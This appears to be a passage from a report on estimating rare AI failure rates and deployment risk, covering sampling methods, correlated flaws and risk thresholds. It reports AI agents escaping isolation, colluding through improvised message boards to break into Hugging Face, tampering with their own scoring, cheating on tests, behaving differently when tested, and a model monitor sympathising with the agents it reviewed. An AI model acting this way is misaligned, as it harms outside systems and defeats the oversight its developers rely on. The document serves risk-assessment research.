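Most of these tests measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which a computer can calculate without generating any answers. This probability understates the danger because a model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each query and looked for a keyword. The average error was only 0.17, or a factor of 1.5, but sampling at that scale can't measure the very small probabilities where large errors are easiest to make.

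The method assumes that test queries and live queries come from the same distribution. Attackers who adapt to the model and users who find new uses for it break this assumption. The tests of the method also extrapolated by at most three powers of ten, while going from 1,000 test queries to one day of the running example would require more than six.

#### When the forecast is too low

In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic in a public chat dataset. They measured the probability that a response begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one case, chosen to illustrate a large error, it was about 60 times too low even though the deployment set was only eight times the size of the test set.

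A shift between test and live prompts can't explain that case, because the researchers split a single set of prompts at random. They trace errors in the method to three sources. The first is chance variation in the top scores, which usually makes the forecast too high. The second is a tail that curves away from the straight line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is a rare kind of prompt that is missing from the test set. If one prompt in 100 million is of this kind, a test set of a million will probably contain none, but ten billion live prompts will contain about a hundred.

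The queries in the original tests were probably more alike than real prompts, since a model wrote them all from similar instructions. This may be why the forecasts in those tests were too high more often than too low.

No forecasting formula can recover information that the test prompts don't contain. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore train the model itself so that its highest risk scores fall near the line, while blocking changes that would raise any score. The developer has to know which kind of failure to train against. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, the training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, where they allowed only small changes to one small model, the typical reduction was a factor of 3.3.

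### Making rare failures common

All these forecasts start from the elicitation probabilities of individual prompts. When these are small, measuring them by repeated sampling takes many samples, so researchers have looked for ways to make failures more frequent and then correct the estimate for the increase. Wu and Hilton began with a narrow version of the problem in 2024. Jones and colleagues describe that work as estimating how often a model would produce one particular token across a set of artificial prompts. Methods from 2026 deal with whole answers.

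#### Importance sampling

Angell and colleagues use *importance sampling*. They draw answers from an altered, less safe copy of the model and weight each harmful answer by the probability that the original model would write it, divided by the probability that the altered copy would. The average of these weights, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates how often the original fails. If the altered copy writes a certain harmful answer 10% of the time and the original writes it once in a million times, each appearance counts as 0.00001 of a failure.

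The researchers make the unsafe copy by adding a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which makes it less likely to refuse. They then adjust the strength of the change. If the copy differs too much from the original, it writes answers that the original almost never would, and a few heavily weighted answers can dominate the estimate.

The importance-sampling estimates generally agreed with direct counts from the repeated-sampling test, which had 10,000 answers per request. Importance sampling used 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate a probability of about 10⁻⁴ from 500. The comparison left out requests with a direct count of zero, so it couldn't check the lowest estimates.

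For one request about demeaning people because of their gender, the method estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² probability that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful answer. One of 25 ordinary rewordings raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³, about 300 million times higher. A very low estimate for a single wording is therefore poor evidence of the failure rate for the wordings that users will choose.

#### Reversing the safety training

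Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, estimate a model's failure rate by mixing its token probabilities with those of a less safe variant. They measure the failure rate at several mixtures where failures are common, then extend the trend to the original model. They tested this on a small model, Qwen 3 4B.

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) describes a method that needs only one such measurement. The method compares a model before and after safety training to find how the training changed each token's probability, then shifts the probabilities in the opposite direction until the model fails often. In one case, the model had to write a program that compares two secret codes without leaking information through its running time, and it failed if it wrote an ordinary equality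 test.

The method requires grading about 1,000 answers from the amplified model. The share that fail gives the failure rate at that level of amplification, and the token probabilities of the failed answers show how fast the rate falls as amplification decreases. The estimate for the original model relies on the assumption that the logarithm of the failure rate keeps falling in a straight line.

The researchers checked 41 estimates against separate direct counts, and 37 were within a factor of three, at rates down to about 10⁻⁵. They also reweighted the same answers by importance sampling, which was often more accurate but sometimes failed badly. In one programming task, the amplified model produced none of the faulty programs that made up the real failures, and importance sampling gave a rate 77 times too low, while the straight-line estimate was only 31% too high. On the same task with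 a version of the model from earlier in the safety training, the straight-line estimate was five times too high and importance sampling was off by about a third. Without a direct count, an auditor doesn't know which situation applies, although a large gap between the two estimates is a warning.

#### Searching through variations

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unchanged. The method cuts a finished answer at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It then accepts or rejects the new version using a rule that favours rare answers by a known amount, and later corrects for that bias.

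The researchers tested this search on a tiny model that writes children's stories, to estimate how often it produces text that is very hard to read. With about as much computing as it took to sample 4.2 million stories directly, the search reached probabilities several powers of ten lower than direct sampling could. The researchers think the lowest estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, though more sampling could change them substantially. Many of the rarest texts were one syllable repeated dozens of times.

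The three methods with the most detailed checks differ in what they require:

| Method | What it needs | What it assumes | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | The model's weights | The unsafe copy produces the same kinds of failure | 10,000 direct answers per request |
| Reichherzer and colleagues | Token probabilities before and after safety training | The logarithm of the failure rate follows a straight line | Direct counts for 41 cases |
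| Dorman and colleagues | Only the model's answers | A score rises gradually towards failure, and the search runs long enough | 4.2 million direct samples |

Dorman and colleagues' method is the easiest for outsiders to use, but it needs a score that shows how close an answer is to failure, such as reading difficulty. If a grader only classifies answers as harmful or not, the tester would have to design such a score.

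Grader errors affect the methods differently. Reichherzer and colleagues used computer programs to recognise insecure code, which leaves little doubt about the grades, while Angell and colleagues used a language model. Amplification reduces the problem of false alarms because real failures are common among the graded answers. But if the grader wrongly flags an answer that the original model often writes, importance sampling gives that answer a large weight, and this one mistake can add more to the estimated failure rate than all the real failures combined.

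Also, researchers have checked these methods only at failure rates high enough to measure by direct counting. Confirming an estimate of 10⁻⁵ with about five observed failures takes 500,000 answers. Confirming 10⁻⁹ the same way would take 5 billion answers and a grader with almost no false alarms, and the methods are supposed to avoid testing on that scale.

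## When must the whole deployment be the unit?

The chance that a whole deployment will pass without a failure depends on both the failure rate per query and whether the copies of a model fail separately or together, so even an exact rate per query isn't enough to calculate it.

Suppose two models will each answer a billion queries, and both have an average failure probability of 10⁻³ per query. The first fails at random, independently on each query, so it will produce about a million failures, and at least one is practically certain. The second has a 1-in-1,000 chance of a flaw from training that makes all billion answers fail, and otherwise it never fails. Its probability of at least one failure over the deployment is therefore only 0.001.

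Models between these two extremes can have the same average:

| Chance that the model has the flaw | Failure rate if it does | Chance of at least one failure in a billion queries | Failures if the flaw is present |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 in 1,000 | practically 100% | 1 million |
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 10% | 10 million |
| 1% | 1 in 10 | 1% | 100 million |
| 0.1% | every query | 0.1% | 1 billion |

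The expected number of failures is a million in every row. If each failure costs $20, the expected cost is always $20 million. In the bottom row, however, the operator has a 1 in 1,000 chance of paying $20 billion, which could bankrupt it, and otherwise pays nothing.

A shared flaw also makes the usual remedy, adding a second copy, ineffective. If two copies answer every query and the service fails only when both are wrong, independent failures would reduce the failure probability from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁶. With the flaw in the bottom row, it stays at 10⁻³ because the second copy has the same flaw.

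### Averaging over the models that training might have produced

Let P be the failure probability per query of the model that the developer actually releases. If the developer is uncertain about P, and failures are independent once P is known, the deployment probability over n queries is

E[1 − (1 − P)ⁿ].

The E averages over the possible values of P, each weighted by how plausible it is. The earlier formula for independent queries puts the average of P inside the brackets instead. This always gives a result at least as high, because once a failure is nearly certain, a larger P adds almost nothing to the chance of seeing one. The deployment probability also can't be lower than the average of P, which is the chance of failure on a single query. An average of 0.001 therefore allows any deployment probability from 0.001 to almost 1.

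Ordinary uncertainty about a low rate has a similar effect. Suppose a developer considers failure rates of 10⁻⁸, 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻¹² per query equally likely and plans for a billion queries. The chances of at least one failure are nearly 100%, 9.5% and 0.1%, which average to 37%. The middle rate alone would give 9.5%, and the average rate would give 97%. A developer who reports only a best estimate of the rate can therefore greatly understate or overstate the chance of failure.

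### What a clean record shows

When failures are independent, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate from a record with no failures. That record's value as evidence against a shared flaw depends on how often the flaw would have caused failures.

Let θ be the prior chance that a flaw is present and r the failure rate that it would cause. If a model without the flaw never fails, the chance that the flaw is present after n clean queries is

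θ(1 − r)ⁿ / [θ(1 − r)ⁿ + 1 − θ].

Starting from a prior chance of 0.1%, a clean record has very different effects on different flaws:

| When the flaw causes a failure | After 1 clean query | After 10,000 | After a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| On every query | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| On 1 query in 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0000045% | practically 0 |
| On 1 query in 10 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| Only after an event that has not yet happened | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

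The most damaging flaw in the first table is the easiest to rule out, because a single good answer is enough. Flaws survive testing when they depend on a trigger that was absent from the tests. The trigger could be a phrase that a malicious developer planted, a date, or an opportunity to misbehave. If a model would misuse control of a company's servers but has never had such control, a billion ordinary conversations contain no trials of that behaviour. The relevant exposure is the number of times the model has had that control.

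The end of testing could trigger failures. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could have a clean record before release and then misbehave. If the trigger is a date or a news event, all copies may encounter it at about the same time, leaving the operator little chance to learn from the first failure.

### Is misalignment a shared flaw?

Researchers call a model *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Every copy of a model uses the same weights, the numbers learned in training. If those weights contain a harmful aim, all the copies have it, so asking a million copies the same question is closer to questioning one copy repeatedly than to collecting a million independent answers.

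The natural unit of evidence for such an aim is the model version, and there are few of those. The rule that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods gives a rough estimate of the risk. If ten versions have shown no such aim, an assessor with no prior opinion would give the next version an 11 in 12 chance of being free of it too, which leaves a risk of about 8% however many billions of queries the ten versions answered. The versions also aren't fully independent, because developers reuse training data and methods.

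Experiments support the idea that one fault in training can cause many kinds of failure. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a model that the company deliberately trained on 80 real training environments where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computers, tampered with its own scoring and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models misbehaved less in the cybersecurity simulations. Testing for only one of these behaviours would not have shown what they had in common.

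Most observed misbehaviour, however, varies from run to run. Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in most runs of Anthropic's simulated cybersecurity test, but not in all of them, so it didn't have a fixed fault that appeared every time. The bottom row of the first table therefore describes such cases poorly. Testing can also find this kind of misbehaviour more easily, since a behaviour that appears in 30% of runs is easy to find.

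The reply is weaker as a general reassurance. Runs can vary randomly and still share a cause, just as loaded dice still give different numbers. The variation also depends on the situation, so a behaviour that occurs in 30% of runs in one test may almost never occur in ordinary use and occur nearly every time somewhere else. If all copies meet a situation where it occurs nearly every time, they will mostly do the same thing.

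The known cases are also a selected group. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which an agent clearly acted against its user's intentions, 25 of them involving some element of both overreach and deception. The agent didn't effectively disable a monitor or erase the evidence in any of the 44, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But METR relied mostly on public reports and can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't notice or disclose. No such list would include flaws that haven't yet had an opportunity to cause an incident.

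### Copies that influence one another

Copies can also fail together because one affects another. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym, in which each agent had to break into a practice program through a specified weakness. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages through a shared internal service, and about 700 took part in a break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own report didn't give the number of agents, but the company confirmed METR's figure, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

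The share of agents that took part in the attack depends on the denominator. It is 58% among agents that used the message board and over 90% among the 533 that had already been active there for at least four hours when the attack began. The first figure is lower probably because many of the other agents had stopped before the attack or arrived after it. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents in all, the share is 3.5%.

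These percentages are not the probability that an isolated agent would attack. METR found that participation rose rapidly from about 20% to over 90% of the agents on the board after one agent showed that a way in worked. Some agents handed out tasks, and others built on what their peers had posted. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Refusals were rare, though one agent called the activity malicious and stayed out. A handful considered reporting the activity to a human, but none did.

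Agents that influence one another can raise the attack rate per agent without changing the chance that an attack occurs. Suppose that 1,000 agents each have a 1-in-100,000 chance of starting an attack without encouragement. If they are isolated, there is a 1% chance of at least one attacker, and the average number of attackers is 0.01. If they can communicate and 90% join any attack that starts, the chance of an attack is still 1%, but the average number of attackers is nine. The rate per agent is then 900 times higher, but a developer who tested agents one at a time would measure the lower rate.

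Communication can also make an attack more likely to succeed. Suppose an attack takes three discoveries, and each agent has a 1-in-100 chance of making any given one. An agent working alone has a one-in-a-million chance of making all three, so the chance that at least one of 1,000 isolated agents succeeds is 0.1%. If the agents share their discoveries, only one agent needs to make each, and the group's chance of success is above 99.9%. The real agents worked in a similar way. One found working login details and posted them, and another later gained deeper access. METR concludes that the group reached milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone.

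#### Shared causes and influence together

It is hard to say how much of the behaviour came from the agents influencing each other and how much from what they had in common. About 95% of them were copies of one internal research model, and most of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. They also had the same kind of task, which many of them couldn't complete honestly. OpenAI reports that among the test's 898 tasks there are 198 that no model has solved. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the message board.

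METR used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in how the test was scored because they hoped knowing this would help them cheat. Only 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 said they wanted to help their peers (an agent could have several motives). This suggests that many copies reached the same conclusion for the same reason, and that the messages mainly gave them the means to attack. METR did not check the classifications in detail. It also had no access to the main research model, so it couldn't replay the incident without the messages to see how many agents would still have attacked.

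The incident combined impossible tasks, persistent models, and messages from other agents. Across a deployment of this size, that combination was more likely than OpenAI's phrase "rare and unexpected confluence of events" suggests, though the phrase may be fair for a single agent. If 20,000 agents were spread evenly over the tasks, about 4,400 had a task that no model had ever solved. Agents had also been leaving one another messages during training since May, and OpenAI found that training had reinforced the use of improvised channels. Another message board had started about five hours before the main one. Removing the agent that founded the main board would therefore probably not have prevented the others from finding each other.

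The instructions and software that OpenAI normally uses as safeguards in its products would have helped. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that they could reduce a model's propensity to attack systems outside its task more than a hundredfold. How much this lowers the deployment probability depends on the starting point. If an average of ten agents in a group would otherwise start an attack, a hundredfold reduction lowers that average to 0.1 and the chance of at least one attack from practically 100% to 9.5%, which is still high if the other agents would join an attack once one had started it.

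The 700 attackers count statistically as roughly one event. If the 1,200 agents had acted independently, the number of attackers would typically vary by only about 17 from one test to the next. Because the agents influence one another, nearly none or nearly all of them could attack in the next test. To estimate how often such a break-in happens, a developer has to count each whole group of agents, with its means of communication, as a single trial.

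### What do AI risk limits count?

An operator needs a limit to judge whether a deployment probability is low enough. A *risk threshold* is the highest acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. A *capability threshold* is the level of capability at which a model's developer must add safeguards or stop. An operator can convert only a risk threshold directly into a failure probability, and only if it specifies a period and the systems it covers.

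*Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, gives aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight hour as an example of a risk threshold (citing Koessler et al., 2024). It also warns against the analogy and reports that participants in discussions around the AI Action Summit saw difficulties in setting similar limits for AI. Unlike AI, aviation has a long accident record from which to derive a limit. A flight hour also means much the same for every aircraft of a type, whereas an hour of a chat service and an hour of one agent have little in common.

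*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out the European Union's voluntary safety and security rules for providers of the most advanced models. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, providers must define measurable risk tiers based on capabilities before they assess a model, and they decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. Setting the tiers in advance stops a company from relaxing its standard when a release is due, but two companies can set very different standards.

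The law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, adds that providers should repeat the risk assessment at least every 12 months. This is an interval between reviews, like the interval between tests of a valve, so it doesn't turn the provider's limit into a yearly probability.

*California SB 53* (2025) is more specific about harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a kind listed in the law, such as one in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical weapon. The definition sets a level of severity but no numerical probability or time period. *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that large developers must describe the thresholds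 they use to decide whether a model has capabilities that could pose such a risk, so the law relies on capability thresholds that the companies choose.

Because the definition requires a "single incident", it would not cover 1,000 deaths that a model with billions of users contributed to in 1,000 unrelated conversations. If a shared flaw caused as many deaths on one day, lawyers could argue over whether that was one incident or 1,000. A limit on single incidents therefore covers some of the danger of copies failing together, but misses harm that builds up in small amounts.

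Company frameworks are mostly about capability. A comparison by the Future of Life Institute (November 2025) describes one with three levels. The company may release a model that gives no significant help with a catastrophic scenario, must hold back one that gives significant help, and must stop developing one that could "uniquely enable" such a scenario. The word "uniquely" makes the limit depend on other companies' models. Once one model offers a dangerous ability, a second model with the same ability no longer uniquely enables anything, even though there are now two sources of danger.

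Another framework in the comparison sets a numerical limit on how often the model may answer certain biological and chemical requests. This limit is a probability per demand, measured on a chosen set of requests, and the framework does not limit exposure. If the limit were 1 in 20, the chat service in the earlier filter example, which receives 25,000 dangerous requests a day, could comply and still answer 1,250 of them daily.

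Risk reports can provide evidence about incidents without giving a rate. For its report on February and March 2026, METR scored overreach and deception by several companies' models on a four-tier severity scale, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. METR chose many of the cases because they were interesting, so dividing the number of cases by the models' total use would not give a meaningful probability.

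The limits therefore differ in almost everything that a conversion would need:

| Limit | What it states | Period | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, catastrophic condition | Probability of a severe outcome | One flight hour | One failure condition in one type of aircraft |
| EU code | Capability tiers and a risk level that the provider chooses | None fixed by the code | One model |
| California SB 53 | Severity, with no numerical probability | None | One incident involving a model |
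| Framework with three levels | Capability, compared with what else is available | None | One model |
| Framework with an answer rate | Probability per test request | None | One model |

One advantage of a capability threshold over a rate per query is that the model version is the right unit, because all copies of a model have the same capabilities. But a group of agents can do more than its members can alone, as the Hugging Face break-in showed, so testing one agent at a time may place a model in too low a tier. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) concludes that not all thresholds should be based on the model. They can also be based on the probability and severity of harm or on how people deploy the system. The survey adds that companies may underestimate a risk, deliberately or not, and so stay below a threshold, which is a reason to prefer measures that outsiders can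 check.

### From a yearly limit to a budget per query

Suppose a regulator allowed one chat service a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of contributing to an incident as severe as California's law describes. The number is assumed, though it matches the US benchmark for damage to a reactor core. With 912.5 billion messages a year, the budget per message is

10⁻⁴ / (9.125 × 10¹¹) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁶.

Most dangerous answers would not lead to such an incident. If one in a million did, the service could give about 100 dangerous answers a year, which is a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per message. The one-in-a-million figure is a guess.

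If the regulator meant the limit to cover ten services of equal size, each would get a tenth of it, or about 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁷ incidents per message. An engineer can't calculate a service's per-message limit without knowing whether the regulator's limit applies to one model, one company or the whole industry.

If the true average probability per message is within the budget, the service meets the yearly limit, because the chance of at least one incident can never exceed the expected number of incidents. This holds whether or not the messages are independent. But the budget may be much stricter than necessary. A model with a 1-in-10,000 chance of having a flaw that causes a disaster on every message would meet the yearly limit exactly, even though its average probability per message would be about 900 billion times the budget.

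Replacing the true average with a measured rate is dangerous because the measured rate describes only one model under the conditions that have arisen so far, while the true average includes the chance that the model has a flaw no one has seen. If a model has a 1% chance of having a flaw that will cause a disaster later in the year, its measured rate may be zero until then, but its yearly risk is 100 times the limit of 0.01%.

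An operator can avoid this error by giving the hidden flaw its own share of the limit:

yearly risk ≤ D + np.

Here D is the chance that a shared flaw causes an incident during the year, n is the number of messages, and p is the probability of an incident from ordinary, scattered failures on one message. If each part gets half the limit, D may be at most 5 × 10⁻⁵, and p at most 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁷. More testing can help with p until the number of tests becomes impractical, but it helps little with D if the tests never contain the flaw's trigger.

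The record of past model versions cannot support such a low D either. Under the same rule as before, an assessor with no prior opinion would need to see about 20,000 versions without an incident before putting the chance of an incident in the next version at 5 × 10⁻⁵. The evidence has to come from knowledge of how training shapes models, from methods that examine a model's internal workings, or from limits on what a flawed model could do.

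*Bayesian networks* can help to keep track of such evidence. They are diagrams in which arrows run from causes to effects, with a probability for each effect given its causes. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*, propose them for modelling AI-enabled cyber risks. A shared flaw can appear as one cause with an arrow to every copy, so the calculation doesn't treat the copies as independent. The result still depends on the probability assigned to the flaw, but the network makes that assumption visible.

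#### Safeguards that don't share the flaw

If the operator can't show that D is small, they can try to make sure that a flaw in the model isn't enough to cause a disaster. Aviation rules take the same approach by requiring that no single failure be catastrophic, almost regardless of its probability. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a dangerous flaw, and an independent barrier would stop 99 out of 100 disasters that the flaw could cause. The risk is then 10⁻⁴, which equals the yearly limit. If the barrier is another copy of the same model and has the same flaw, the risk may remain 1%.

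This is a practical problem for oversight because people increasingly rely on models to check other models. METR's investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and six days on OpenAI's premises. They gave much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the break-in. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, it failed to state explicitly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR saw no specific sign that the model was lying, but couldn't rule it out.

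OpenAI concludes that every security goal needs several independent controls, so that an attacker has to defeat them all. But independence is hard to guarantee against capable agents. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents off the internet, but they got out through a weakness, unknown to OpenAI and its supplier, in the internal service. Once one agent finds such a weakness and tells the others, a barrier that would stop 99 out of 100 agents acting alone may stop none of them.
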